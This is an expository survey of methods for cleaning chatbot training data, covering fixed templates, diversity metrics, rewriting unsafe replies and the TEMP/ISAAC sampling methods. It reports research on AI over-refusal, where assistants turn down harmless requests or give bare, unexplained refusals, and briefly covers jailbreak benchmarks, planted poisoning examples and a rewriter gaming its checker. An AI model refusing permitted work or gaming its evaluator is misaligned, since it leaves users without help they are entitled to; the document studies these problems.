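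Varied replies can carry as little information about the context as fixed ones. When Xu and colleagues' system changes the subject, it names one of 1,087 topics at random, so the reply has an entropy of about 10.1 bits. Knowing the context does not reduce that entropy, so the context and the reply share zero bits of information.

In a whole corpus, only some replies become templates. Let $q$ be their share, let $F$ be 1 for a replaced reply and 0 for the rest, and let $R'$ stand for the replies after the change. If the fixed sentence appears nowhere else, then

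$$I(C;R') = I(C;F) + (1-q)\, I(C;R \mid F=0)$$

The first term measures all that the template contributes, which is the information that the detector flagged something. It is at most 0.88 bits per reply when 30% of examples are replaced, the share that Xu and colleagues' classifier flagged on Reddit. The second term is the information that the untouched replies still share with their contexts.

However, the number of bits a reply shares with its context doesn't measure how useful the reply is. An insult aimed at the user's religion shares more information with the context than a general insult does, but removing it is no loss. Shared information is also hard to calculate for real conversations, because contexts rarely repeat. Researchers therefore use other measures, each of which captures part of the loss.

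### The usual measures and what they miss

DIST-2 measures variety by counting pairs of neighbouring words:

$$\text{DIST-2} = \frac{\text{number of different word pairs}}{\text{number of all word pairs}}$$

Xu and colleagues' apology has 17 words, which form 16 pairs, all different. One copy has a DIST-2 score of 1.0, and a hundred copies together score 0.01. DIST-2 also tends to fall as a collection grows, because common pairs repeat, so scores are comparable only between collections of similar size.

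In dialogue papers, "entropy" usually means the formula above applied to words or short phrases instead of whole replies. Like DIST-2, it doesn't depend on the context. Randomly shuffling all the replies in a corpus would barely change either score, although most of the conversations would no longer make sense.

Liang and colleagues use two kinds of perplexity to measure how well a reply fits its context. Forward perplexity is the ordinary kind, from a model trained to predict replies from contexts. For backward perplexity they train a model to predict contexts from replies:

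$$\text{backward} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_t \log p(c_t \mid r, c_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $|c|$ is the length of the context. A lower score is meant to be better on both measures, but forward perplexity is low for any predictable reply, including a bland stock phrase that would fit almost any context. Backward perplexity is closer to a measure of shared information, since it rises when the reply gives no clue to what the user said. However, a chatbot could score very well on it by repeating the user's slur word for word.

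BLEU compares a reply with a reference reply written by a person. If $p_n$ is the share of the reply's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, then

$$\text{BLEU-4} = \text{BP} \times \exp\Big(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\Big)$$

where BP is a penalty for replies shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "I have found five hotels for you, and all of them have free parking." The same sentence with "six" in place of "five" scores 0.78, although the number is wrong. "There are five places with free parking" is correct but scores zero, because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference.

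Task success, the share of conversations in which the assistant gives the user everything they asked for, is the best measure for detecting missing facts. If a booking depends on $k$ replies, and each has a probability $q$ of becoming a template, the chance that all the facts get through is $(1-q)^k$. With $q$ at 5% and four such replies, that is 81%. But an assistant can insult the user and still succeed. Liang and colleagues use replies in which placeholders stand for the facts, as in "The phone number is [phone]", so their success rate doesn't show whether the number itself is right. Casual conversation usually has no task, so task success can't be measured there.

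### Templates on the DiaSafety test set

Liang and colleagues tested template replacement on the 1,095 test examples of DiaSafety, Sun and colleagues' dataset of replies that are unsafe in context. One of their detectors was BBF, a 2019 classifier trained partly on messages that crowdworkers wrote to fool it. They replaced each reply that BBF flagged with a template, first in the human replies and then in two chatbots' replies to the same contexts. The results appear in their 2023 paper on TEMP, a method that borrows replies from similar conversations, and in *Exploring Intrinsic Alignments within Text Corpus* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which covers TEMP's successor, ISAAC.

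| | Human replies | With templates | BlenderBot | With templates | DialoGPT | With templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies | 54.2% | 79.6% | 54.8% | 64.0% | 73.5% | 73.4% |
| DIST-2 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Entropy | 9.14 | 8.08 | 7.22 | 4.29 | 6.89 | 5.85 |
| "Engagingness" | 42.4 | 25.5 | 65.7 | 41.1 | 34.7 | 23.5 |
| Forward perplexity | 45.8 | 43.4 | 18.9 | 24.6 | 18.4 | 24.6 |
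| Backward perplexity | 79.5 | 80.1 | 80.7 | 81.1 | 80.5 | 80.9 |

BBF caught 278 of the 501 unsafe human replies, and variety fell on both measures. Forward perplexity improved by 5%, even though a fixed sentence doesn't fit any particular context. For the chatbots, it got worse by about a third, probably because a template is easier to predict than what people write on Reddit but harder to predict than a chatbot's own stock phrases. Forward perplexity is therefore a poor measure of how informative replies are, since it can improve or worsen when they become less informative.

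The "engagingness" score, which falls sharply, comes from a classifier trained to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews. It doesn't measure whether anyone would want to continue the conversation. The classifier may well give a low score to any apology, so part of the fall could come from the template's tone.

The DialoGPT replies became less varied but no safer. Either BBF mostly flagged replies that were already safe, or the template was unsafe in some of these contexts. The second explanation is quite possible because DiaSafety includes messages from suicidal users, and a stock reply to them could count as ignoring the risk.

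Backward perplexity hardly changed. In a further test on the 501 unsafe human replies, it was 82.3 for the originals, 83.0 for BBF's templates, and 77.4 for GPT-4's replacements. This suggests that the unsafe replies contained little information about their contexts, so a template couldn't remove much. GPT-4's advantage may partly come from longer answers that repeat the user's words. Still, on a forum, the main loss from using a template is probably the good reply that the chatbot could have learned instead. In a hotel assistant's data, the flagged reply itself may contain something worth keeping.

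### What people thought of the two fixed replies

Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers read two conversations, one with one of their safer chatbots and one with the unmodified BlenderBot, and choose which chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Chatbot | Preferred it | Preferred BlenderBot | Replies that changed the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
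| Trained to apologise | 40% | 60%* | not reported |
| Trained to change the subject | 46% | 54% | 0.0% |
| With a safety classifier | 45% | 55% | 2.6% |
| With a sensitive-topic classifier | 37% | 63%* | 8.0% |
| With both classifiers | 50% | 50% | 8.0% |

Training the chatbot to apologize made it less appealing, while training it to change the subject made no significant difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that a new topic is more engaging because it can start a conversation. But the chatbot trained to change the subject never did so in the conversations that people judged, so their votes can't reflect a liking for it. Nor did anyone compare the two chatbots directly, and the six-point gap between their results in separate comparisons could be due to chance.

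The last two rows are a closer test of how people react to a template they actually see. Both chatbots changed the subject in about one reply in twelve, yet one clearly lost to BlenderBot and the other matched it. Xu and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. Their results weakly support changing the subject rather than apologizing, but don't show how often a chatbot can do so before people mind.

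### Uniform refusals in current assistants

Modern assistants also learned a template, the refusal. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified the refusals. GPT-4o, released in 2024, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Of those 144 refusals, 72% were the same one-line apology saying it couldn't assist with the request. Even if the rest all differed from one another, the entropy of the 144 refusals would be about 2.3 bits, compared with 7.2 if every one were different.

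Newer models refuse without giving a reason much less often. GPT-5.3 gave no reason in 9% of its refusals, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 4%. Across all the models, 39% of refusals also offered something safe and useful instead, such as general information, but only 7% of GPT-4o's did.

A bare refusal is worst when the request was harmless. Over-refusal means turning down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, as with the question about killing a Python process. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), safety training that makes a model refuse more harmful prompts often also makes it refuse more of these harmless ones. The user gets a refusal that doesn't identify the problem and has to guess which word to change.

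Researchers test for over-refusal with collections of harmless prompts that look dangerous. XSTest has 250, written by hand, and OR-Bench has 80,000. Current large models make few errors on the older tests, which *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) describes as "close to saturated". Over-refusal persists in specialised work. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that small models meant to run on an organisation's own computers became more likely to refuse when the prompt invoked legal authority, although one might expect the opposite.

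Users also care how an assistant refuses. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected 3,840 ratings from 480 people, who imagined a harmless or malicious reason for a request and then rated the reply. Flat refusals did worst. Refusals with an explanation and offers of related information did better, and "partial compliance", a general answer without usable details, had less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal. The imagined motive made almost no difference.

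These ratings measure satisfaction, not how safe or informative a reply is. People liked full answers best even when they were playing someone malicious. The partial answers were deliberately vague, with no mention that anything was withheld, so some of their appeal may come from hiding the refusal. Zheng and colleagues also found that reward models, which score replies during training, often ranked partial compliance last among the ways of refusing. That may be why the assistants in the study seldom used it.

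### Safe-completions

In August 2025 OpenAI described a method that trains models away from uniform refusals. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that earlier models learned to sort requests into those to answer and those to refuse. With safe-completions, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, the training judges the answer instead of the request. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer without dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a short reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each reply $i$ by

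$$r_i = h_i \times s_i$$

where $h_i$ is its helpfulness and $s_i$ its safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a bare refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, while a refusal with good alternatives scores 1 and 0.6. The second earns six times the reward. A dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 earns nothing, however helpful it is. But a refusal with no helpfulness at all would also earn nothing, so the formula gives a model a reason to prefer refusing to causing harm only if refusals get some credit for helpfulness. OpenAI's scoring gives that credit to clear, well-reasoned refusals.

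Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusals and one with safe-completions, and also compared OpenAI's o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. Reviewers judged replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, drawn from real ChatGPT use. The helpfulness figures exclude ties.

| | Judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
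| o3, refusals | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, safe-completions | 90% | 56% |

The matched pair is better evidence for the method, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. An automatic grader also found that the matched model's safe replies to malicious prompts were more helpful, by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which scores a hard refusal 1, for "no value", and safety advice 2. The human reviewers didn't use this scale, so their verdict is more convincing. However, the matched model was slightly less safe than its counterpart on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly minor.

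Other researchers also treat refusals as a matter of degree. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) scores responses from 1 (a direct answer) to 5 (scolding the user or ending the conversation). A refusal that offers a useful alternative gets a 2, and a plain refusal gets a 3. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the decision to refuse but adjusts the model's activations as it writes, so that the refusal includes an explanation and something constructive.

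### When a fixed sentence is the better choice

If 30% of BlenderBot's 1.5 billion Reddit examples need a new reply, a developer can use a one-sentence template for all 450 million. Lawyers or clinicians can approve every word before release, and developers can count how often the chatbot uses the template with a simple text search.

Sharing no information with the context can also be an advantage, because a reply that is the same whatever the user wrote can't repeat a slur or reveal how to make a weapon. The user controls only whether the reply appears. But its wording has to suit every context that triggers it, and Xu and colleagues' apology thanks the user for sharing, which is an odd answer to a racist joke.

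More informative refusals can criticise the request as wrong, which bare ones mostly avoid. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o did this in only 4% of its refusals, compared with 61% for GPT-5.3 and 82% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models did so in around 40% of refusals about suicide and self-harm, where clinical guidance calls for a non-judgmental attitude. A fixed message written by clinicians, with a crisis line number, would be safer there than an improvised reply that might shame the user.

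Deflection can also work against abuse. Xu and colleagues review a 2020 study of a chatbot in Amazon's Alexa Prize competition, in which avoiding the subject and using the user's name did more to stop users from offending again than confronting them, asking for their reasons or showing empathy. In other studies, people preferred emotional, apologetic replies to evasive ones, and their preferences depended on the kind of offence. These findings are compatible because the reply people like best needn't be the one that changes their behaviour.

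A developer can write several templates and choose between them by the type of harm. The choice among eight templates can convey up to three bits about the context, enough to treat an insult differently from a suicidal message. A booking assistant's template can also leave a gap that the program fills from the search result, as in "I found [number] hotels for you". Casual conversation has no database to fill such a gap, so keeping the content of a flagged reply requires writing a new reply.

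## Rewriting a bad reply to fit its conversation

A rewritten reply can leave out the insult and still answer the user's question, such as how many hotels there are. Researchers at first paid people to write such replies and trained small models to imitate them. More recent projects use large language models to write the replies.

### SafeConv: a checker, a tagger and a rewriter

*SafeConv* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) took 160,000 Chinese dialogues from the social network Weibo and had three annotators check each one. An annotator who found a reply unsafe marked the words that made it unsafe and wrote a safe replacement. The instructions ruled out replacements that would end the conversation, such as "OK". A reply counted as unsafe if any of the three annotators objected to it, which gave 26,847 unsafe replies.

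In one example, a user threatens to punch Bill for eating a doughnut. The reply calls the user a fool and adds that there is no need to go to war over something so trivial. The safe version replaces the insult with "You are too impulsive" and keeps the advice.

The researchers trained three models on these annotations.

| Model | What it does | Result on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | Labels a reply safe or unsafe, given the context | F1 of 74.6 (single annotator: 81.3) |
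| Tagger | Marks the unsafe words | F1 of 56.3 (single annotator: 76) |
| Rewriter | Writes a safe reply from the context and the unsafe reply | BLEU of 0.63 |

The rewriter doesn't use the tagger's marks, which explain why the checker flagged a reply. When the researchers hid the marked words from the checker, its label changed for 85.8% of 1,988 flagged replies. BLEU is a weak test of the rewriter because many safe versions share most of their words with the unsafe ones, so copying the unsafe reply unchanged can score well.

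A better test used four Chinese chatbots and 14,632 prompts likely to draw unsafe replies. Each chatbot gave 440 to 503 such replies, and rewriting cut these by 60% to 68%. A rewriter trained without the context left 21% to 59% more unsafe replies than the one trained with it.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the rewriter further on 1,284 of its failures, using reinforcement learning. If $\pi_\theta$ is the rewriter in training, $\pi_0$ the rewriter before this step and $r'$ the new reply to context $c$, the training maximises the average of

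$$p_{\text{safe}}(c, r') - 0.5 - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(r' \mid c)}{\pi_0(r' \mid c)}$$

The first term is the checker's probability that the reply is safe. The last term, with $\beta$ at 0.02, penalises the rewriter for moving far from its earlier behaviour, which makes it harder to score well by using a few odd sentences that the checker rates as safe. After this training, which took about 20 minutes on one GPU, the reduction in unsafe replies reached 80% to 86%.

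Human judgments are better evidence because the checker supplied both the reward and the score. People labelled 92.6% of the original replies unsafe, 36.5% of the first rewriter's and 9.7% of the improved one's. Their average rating of how informative the replies were, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell only from 2.85 to 2.79. But the team rewrote the chatbots' output and never trained a chatbot on the rewrites, so these results are only indirect evidence about cleaning a corpus.

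### Three aims for a new reply

A developer has to decide what the new reply is for. Suppose a user writes, "The internet is down again. My sister touched the router, and women are hopeless with machines." The reply in the data is "True, they're useless. Restart the router, you idiot."

| Aim | What the chatbot reads | What it learns to reply |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the offence and keep the content | The user's message | "Restart the router." |
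| Answer the user constructively | The user's message | "Try restarting the router. Did you see her change a setting? Plenty of women fix these for a living." |
| Acknowledge a fault | The user's message, the original reply and a complaint about being called an idiot | "You're right, that was rude, and I'm sorry. Restarting the router is still worth a try." |

The annotations from Weibo suit the first aim. Editing single words would not be enough here, because a reply without "useless" and "you idiot" would still begin by agreeing with the user. Even the correct edit does not address the remark on women. That may be fine for a helpdesk, but a companion chatbot that never challenges such remarks could seem to accept them.

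Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) built *ProsocialDialog*, a set of 58,137 dialogues in which one speaker brings up something harmful and the other responds constructively. GPT-3 drafted the harmful speaker's lines so that people would not have to invent them. Crowdworkers chose or wrote a rule of thumb for each situation, such as "You should look out for others", and based their answer on it. The team instructed them to ask questions before objecting, show empathy and suggest a better course. Three other workers then checked for incoherent or harsh answers, and the team redid 13.9% of the dialogues after the first check and 3.5% after the second.

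Kim and colleagues trained a chatbot called Prost on these dialogues and six collections of ordinary conversation. In a test on offensive Reddit comments, Prost agreed with 4.6% of them and disagreed with 38.7%, while BlenderBot agreed with 24.2% and disagreed with 14.0%. The researchers advise against training on their dataset alone, because the resulting chatbot could be too negative.

In *SaFeRDialogues*, Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021) collected replies that acknowledge a fault. They started from conversations in which people had provoked a chatbot and took excerpts ending in an unsafe message. One crowdworker wrote a complaint about the message, and another responded politely to the complaint. After checking, the researchers kept 7,881 dialogues, in which the unsafe message is part of the context rather than the reply.

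After training on this data, BlenderBot apologised in response to about 90% of complaints, up from 19.2%. In 83% of comparisons, judges found the new chatbot's replies more likely than the old one's to lead to a civil conversation. But apologising doesn't change the chatbot's later behaviour. The chatbot may promise to reflect on what it said and then say the same thing to the next user, so a developer who wants fewer insults still has to clean the original replies.

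The chatbot also apologised when nobody had accused it of anything. A user who exclaimed that it was sexist to deny women the vote got an apology, as if the chatbot had denied it. Another version was trained on ordinary conversations that began with descriptions of the speakers and complaint dialogues that did not. That chatbot used the word "sorry" in 25% of its ordinary replies, and the word suited the conversation in only 40% of those replies. It had apparently learned to apologise whenever the description was missing. Rewritten and untouched examples should therefore have the same format when they are mixed, or the chatbot may learn to respond to the format.

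### Retrieving a suitable reply

A safe replacement for an offensive reply may already exist elsewhere in the data. Ajayi, Negi and colleagues (2024), in *Using Information Retrieval Techniques to Automatically Repurpose Existing Dialogue Datasets*, searched for such replacements in Sun and colleagues' DiaSafety dataset. For each example that their classifier flagged, they used the context as a search query and replaced the reply with the best match from the safe replies, which kept the dataset the same size.

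They compared two search methods. BM25 looks for shared words. SBERT turns the context and each reply into vectors, $e(c)$ and $e(r)$, and picks the reply with the highest cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(c, r) = \frac{e(c) \cdot e(r)}{\lVert e(c) \rVert \, \lVert e(r) \rVert}$$

Three people rated 50 examples from each version of the dataset. The table gives the range of their counts.

| | Original | BM25 | SBERT |
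|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies | 14–16 | 5–6 | 6–7 |
| Relevant replies | 45–49 | 35–39 | 43–47 |

Both methods removed more than half of the unsafe replies, but BM25's replacements were often off topic. In one example, a parent says the authorities removed the father of four children for abuse, and the original reply is "That's a great story." BM25 replaced it with a remark about owning two pairs of shoes and a full face mask, because both texts contain the word "full". SBERT replaced it with advice to get help and focus on the children.

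Choosing a reply by its similarity to the context is risky, because a reply that resembles an offensive remark will often agree with it. When a user mentioned a stereotype that Chinese students cheat, SBERT retrieved a comment about fairness in a country "where cheating is endemic". Ajayi and colleagues give this as an example of a more relevant reply, but here it supports the stereotype. Liang and colleagues instead compare contexts with other contexts, and later train a small model to rephrase replies using the ones they select.

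Retrieved replies can also serve as examples in a prompt. In *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023) prompted the language model OPT-30B with ten of Kim and colleagues' dialogues whose contexts were similar to the conversation it had to answer. Judges found its replies more prosocial than the same model's replies without examples in 71% of comparisons, and less prosocial in 9%. The method needs no training, and the same kind of prompt can guide a model that rewrites a corpus.

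### Rewriting with a large language model

A large language model can rewrite a flagged reply from written instructions, without a training set of human rewrites. The procedure has a few steps:

1. Give the model the context and the aim. Include the flagged reply if it contains anything worth keeping.
2. Run a safety classifier on the new reply, together with its context.
3. Accept the reply if it passes. Otherwise, ask for another one, use a template or delete the example.

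Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2025), in *UnsafeChain*, used such a pipeline to make training data for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They collected prompts from six datasets, had an eight-billion-parameter model answer them, and checked the answers with Llama Guard. When it flagged an answer, GPT-4.1 wrote a new one with step-by-step reasoning, and Llama Guard checked the new answer too. This produced 13,604 training examples, most of them from a collection of prompts designed to get around safety training.

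The prompt gave GPT-4.1 only the user's request and asked for a safe, factual and thoughtful answer. GPT-4.1 never saw the bad reply, so it could neither copy the offence nor keep any of the reply's content. In the hotel example, a model given only the user's request would have to guess how many hotels the search found.

The second check catches some of the rewriter's failures. Suppose a rewriter leaves 100 of 1,000 replies offensive, and the checker catches 72% of offensive replies and wrongly rejects 4% of good ones, roughly as Zhang and colleagues' checker did on their test data. It accepts 28 offensive replies and 864 good ones, so 3.1% of the accepted replies are offensive. That share would probably be higher for a rewriter trained to pass that checker, since its remaining failures are likely to be ones the checker misses.

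The classifier used to check rewrites can also reject the best ones. One of the two versions of Prost states a rule of thumb before it replies. That version disagreed with offensive Reddit comments more than twice as often as the other, yet a classifier labelled 19.3% of its replies offensive, compared with 6.0% of the other version's. Kim and colleagues attribute this to replies that repeat an offensive idea in order to reject it, for example by saying that it is wrong to compare gay people to animals. A developer who relies on such a classifier to accept rewrites will end up with a corpus that has fewer objections and more vague politeness.

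A developer who doesn't trust the detector to find the bad replies can rewrite the whole corpus. Halloran and Bhatt (2026) did this in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, using data in which attackers had planted harmful examples. Rewriting from instructions alone lowered the attacks' average success rate from 74.6% to 40.2%, and adding similar harmless examples to the rewriter's prompt lowered it to 30.7%. In one timed test, rewriting took 1.1 minutes and training on the original data took 4.4, so the extra computing time is manageable. However, rewriting the whole corpus also puts every good reply through the rewriter, which may turn dialect and slang into standard prose.

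### Comparisons with deletion and refusal

The cleanest test would delete the flagged replies in one copy of a corpus, rewrite them in another, and train the same chatbot on each. None of these studies did that. Tomar and colleagues came closest, comparing their corrected answers with two datasets built by filtering. *SafeChain* (2025) has 40,000 examples from prompts that a model had answered safely five times out of five. STAR-1 contains the 1,000 best answers left after strict filtering. To match STAR-1's size, they also selected 1,000 examples from their own data, focusing on prompts that had originally drawn bad answers.

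The table shows the share of safe answers that the eight-billion-parameter model gave on three sets of harmful prompts after training on each dataset.

| Training data | Examples | WildJailbreak | StrongReject | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 64.8% | 31.6% | 53.0% |
| *SafeChain* | 40,000 | 68.0% | 42.5% | 59.0% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 67.6% | 48.0% | 57.7% |
| Tomar and colleagues, selected | 1,000 | 73.6% | 44.0% | 59.7% |
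| Tomar and colleagues, all | 13,604 | 77.2% | 49.0% | 59.7% |

The full set of corrections did best on the first two tests, but some of its training prompts came from the same collections as those tests. On JailbreakBench, which it did not draw on, it was barely ahead of the larger filtered set.

When the datasets are the same size, the evidence for correction is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports that the 1,000 selected examples beat STAR-1 in 21 of 36 comparisons, lost 14 and tied one, but the scores in its results tables give 15 wins, 17 losses and 4 ties. On the eight-billion-parameter model, whose mistakes had determined which prompts to correct, the selected examples won six comparisons and lost four. On the seven-billion-parameter model, they won two and lost eight. Corrections may help most when they address the mistakes of the model being trained.

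*SafeChain* also includes a comparison with 40,000 safe replies written by GPT-3.5, a model with strict moderation. The models trained on those replies were the safest, but the training made them worse at mathematics and coding. A rewriting model can therefore affect a chatbot's abilities as well as its tone, so a developer should test the trained chatbot on ordinary tasks as well as safety.

The rewriter's instructions matter too. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, had GPT-4o rewrite about 3,000 ordinary chatbot conversations in different ways. When it only made the replies warmer, two of the four models trained on them became easier to talk into giving harmful answers than they had been before training. When it made the replies warm and de-escalating, and the users blunter and more sceptical, all four models became safer. Rewriting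 only the users' messages produced much of that improvement, so it wasn't due to the de-escalating replies alone. Still, "make this reply kinder" is a poor instruction for cleaning data, because a kind reply can still go along with a harmful request.

*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared rewriting with a fixed notice for live conversations, testing both on the same 1,250 conversations, many of them deliberately harmful. A filter flagged 120 replies. After one rewrite, 117 of them passed a second check, and people judged all 117 safe and relevant. The share of conversations that ended in a safe, relevant reply rose from 85.7% with the notice to 95.0% with rewriting. Some gain was inevitable because a fixed notice never counts as a safe, relevant reply, even when the request is harmful. Users saw the same 30 harmful replies under both methods because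 the filter had not flagged them.

### Where rewriting goes wrong

Rewriters sometimes copy the unsafe reply unchanged, which Zhang and colleagues call parroting, or remove only part of the offence. Their rewriter turned "He is such a stupid person" into "He is such a person", which is still rude and no longer makes sense. The human rewrites also have faults. For example, when a user says they lost their wallet, the approved replacement for a reply calling them stupid is "You are so careless!"

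Changed facts are harder to catch. Cheung and Yang checked 100 of their rewritten samples by hand and found that 95 preserved the content. At that rate, a rewritten corpus of a million replies would contain 50,000 with altered content, and a safety classifier would not reject them for that. If GPT-4o changed "five hotels" to "six hotels", for example, the reply would be just as polite. A program can compare the names and numbers before and after rewriting, but finding other changes takes a human reader. Tomar and colleagues did not have anyone check GPT-4.1's corrections.

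Rewriting can also bring back the uniformity of a template. After training on the polite responses to complaints, BlenderBot gave one of the same five replies 85% of the time, and all five contained the words "I'm sorry, I". That phrase appeared in only 2% of the human responses, so the crowdworkers weren't the cause. Ung and colleagues suggest random sampling instead of beam search. Large models use stock phrases too. Hu and colleagues reviewed 72 rewrites that refused a request and found "violates our policy" in 39% of them. These refusals averaged 61 words, down from 326 in the original replies. Some rewrites on subjects close to self-harm also dropped the details of crisis services.

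People write more varied replies, but hiring them is expensive. Zhang and colleagues paid 57,600 yuan for their annotations, or about 2.15 yuan for each unsafe reply found and rewritten. Xu and colleagues' classifier would flag 450 million Reddit examples, and replacing them at that price would cost nearly a billion yuan. Writers also apply their own standards. Most of the workers who wrote the constructive answers for Kim and colleagues were white, liberal-leaning Americans. In the Weibo data, a user asks whether China's Covid controls are excessive, and the reply agrees that they are. The annotators marked that reply as unsafe and replaced it with one that claims to have no opinion and offers to change the subject. A chatbot trained on this rewrite would learn to avoid a political question.

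Some replies are nothing but an insult. If someone answers a rude remark with "So are you!", removing the insult leaves no reply. The rewriter has to write a new one from the context alone, as GPT-4.1 did, and whether it objects to the remark or asks what happened depends entirely on its instructions. An ordinary reply that someone gave in a similar conversation may work just as well.

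## Choosing replacements from similar conversations: the TEMP and ISAAC methods

TEMP and ISAAC need no safety labels because Liang and colleagues assume that the most common replies in similar conversations are safe. ISAAC, which they presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2025, keeps TEMP's main steps. In *TEMP*, a note on the 2025 paper, Liang (2026) returns to the older name.

According to the note, human-written text already contains human values, so a good sampling strategy can align a model without reinforcement learning. The 2025 paper presents ISAAC more modestly, as a coarse first step that complements human feedback.

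### The algorithm step by step

ISAAC processes each training example as follows:

1. A pretrained language model such as RoBERTa turns every context and every reply into a vector that represents its meaning.
2. The algorithm collects the examples whose contexts are most similar to the current one.
3. It clusters the replies in this group, so that replies with similar meanings fall together.
4. It calculates each cluster's share of the group, $d_k = n_k / n$, where $n_k$ is the number of replies in cluster $k$ and $n$ the number in the group. It then drops the smallest clusters.
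5. It turns the shares into sampling probabilities that favour the large clusters.
6. It draws one or more replies according to these probabilities. These are the pseudo-labels.
7. A model trains on the pseudo-labels as its targets.

In Liang and colleagues' example, a user feels like ending everything but is afraid to, and the reply in the data is "That's a good idea." In similar conversations, other people asked whether the user had sought professional help, asked how long the depression had lasted, or offered to talk. If such replies form the largest clusters, ISAAC will probably pick one of them.

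At the second step, TEMP divides the whole corpus into fixed groups of contexts, while ISAAC finds a new set of neighbours for each example. In task-oriented dialogue, both can use the data's existing labels to group all replies that serve the same purpose, such as giving a phone number and asking about price. TEMP then puts two replies in the same cluster only if they are identical, which works because booking assistants repeat themselves.

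Casual replies rarely repeat word for word, so both methods cluster them with DBSCAN, which groups points that lie close together and marks isolated points as outliers. It doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. Liang and colleagues set the distance threshold to 0.22, with 150 nearest neighbours. A low threshold leaves many small clusters and outliers, while a high one merges dissimilar replies.

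Neither paper's algorithm has a step for the outliers, although how they are handled could matter a good deal. Discarding them removes many one-off insults without extra work. But DBSCAN software usually gives all outliers the same label, and a program that treats this label as a cluster could choose replacements from a large group of unrelated replies.

Without a classifier, the algorithm also cannot identify which replies need replacing, so it draws new targets for all of them. It therefore replaces both insults and thoughtful, unusual replies with common ones.

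### From shares to probabilities

The simplest choice at the fifth step is to draw a reply at random from the group. This doesn't make the corpus any safer, as the first theorem in both papers states. Suppose 15 of the 100 replies in a group are unsafe. On average, random replacement leaves 2.25 of those unsafe and makes 12.75 of the 85 safe replies unsafe, so the total is still 15.

Winner-take-all sampling always draws from the largest cluster. It gives the large clusters the greatest possible advantage, but every example in the group then gets much the same kind of reply. Softmax sampling keeps more variety by giving each cluster a probability of

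$$\hat{d}_k = \frac{\exp\big(d_k / (s\,t)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(d_j / (s\,t)\big)}$$

The temperature $t$ is a setting that the developer chooses. A low temperature favours the large clusters more strongly. The coefficient $s$ adjusts the temperature to each group. With $N_1$, $N_2$ and $N_{\text{last}}$ for the sizes of the largest, second-largest and smallest clusters, ISAAC uses

$$s = \frac{N_1 - N_2}{\max(N_1 - N_{\text{last}},\ \epsilon)}$$

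where $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and prevents division by zero. If the largest cluster is far ahead, $s$ is close to 1 and changes little. If the two largest clusters are nearly equal, $s$ is close to 0 and the softmax becomes much sharper. Liang and colleagues reason that a dominant cluster is already likely enough to be chosen, so the method can afford some variety, whereas a close contest needs more sharpening to keep the replies safe.

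For example, at a temperature of 0.2, the first group of replies has $s = 0.35/0.55 = 0.64$, and the second has $s = 0.10/0.25 = 0.40$.

| Group | Cluster | Share | Sampling probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Safe | 0.60 | 91.2% |
| First | Safe | 0.25 | 5.8% |
| First | Unsafe | 0.10 | 1.8% |
| First | Unsafe | 0.05 | 1.2% |
| Second | Unsafe | 0.45 | 75.2% |
| Second | Safe | 0.35 | 21.5% |
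| Second | Safe | 0.20 | 3.3% |

The method makes replies from the largest cluster more likely to be drawn, whether or not they are safe. In the first group, the chance of drawing an unsafe reply falls from 15% to 3%. In the second, it rises from 45% to 75%, even though most replies there are safe.

The coefficient makes the second result worse. Putting the formula for $s$ into the softmax gives the ratio between the probabilities of the two largest clusters:

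$$\frac{\hat{d}_1}{\hat{d}_2} = \exp\left(\frac{d_1 - d_2}{s\,t}\right) = \exp\left(\frac{d_1 - d_{\text{last}}}{t}\right)$$

The size of the second cluster cancels out, so the largest cluster's advantage depends on how much larger it is than the smallest, not on its lead over the second. For example, if 150 replies fall into clusters of 61, 60 and 29, the first cluster has only one more reply than the second, but the method makes it 2.9 times as likely. If the two are exactly equal, $s$ is zero and the formula divides by zero, because $\epsilon$ prevents this only in the other division.

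The formula printed in the TEMP paper has $N_1 - N_2$ in both the numerator and the denominator, so it equals 1 and adjusts nothing whenever the two largest clusters differ by more than $\epsilon$. This is probably a misprint, since the later paper gives the same indicator with $N_{\text{last}}$. The TEMP paper also describes the intended effect the other way round, with strong sharpening when one cluster dominates. The 2025 version is the better starting point for reproducing the method.

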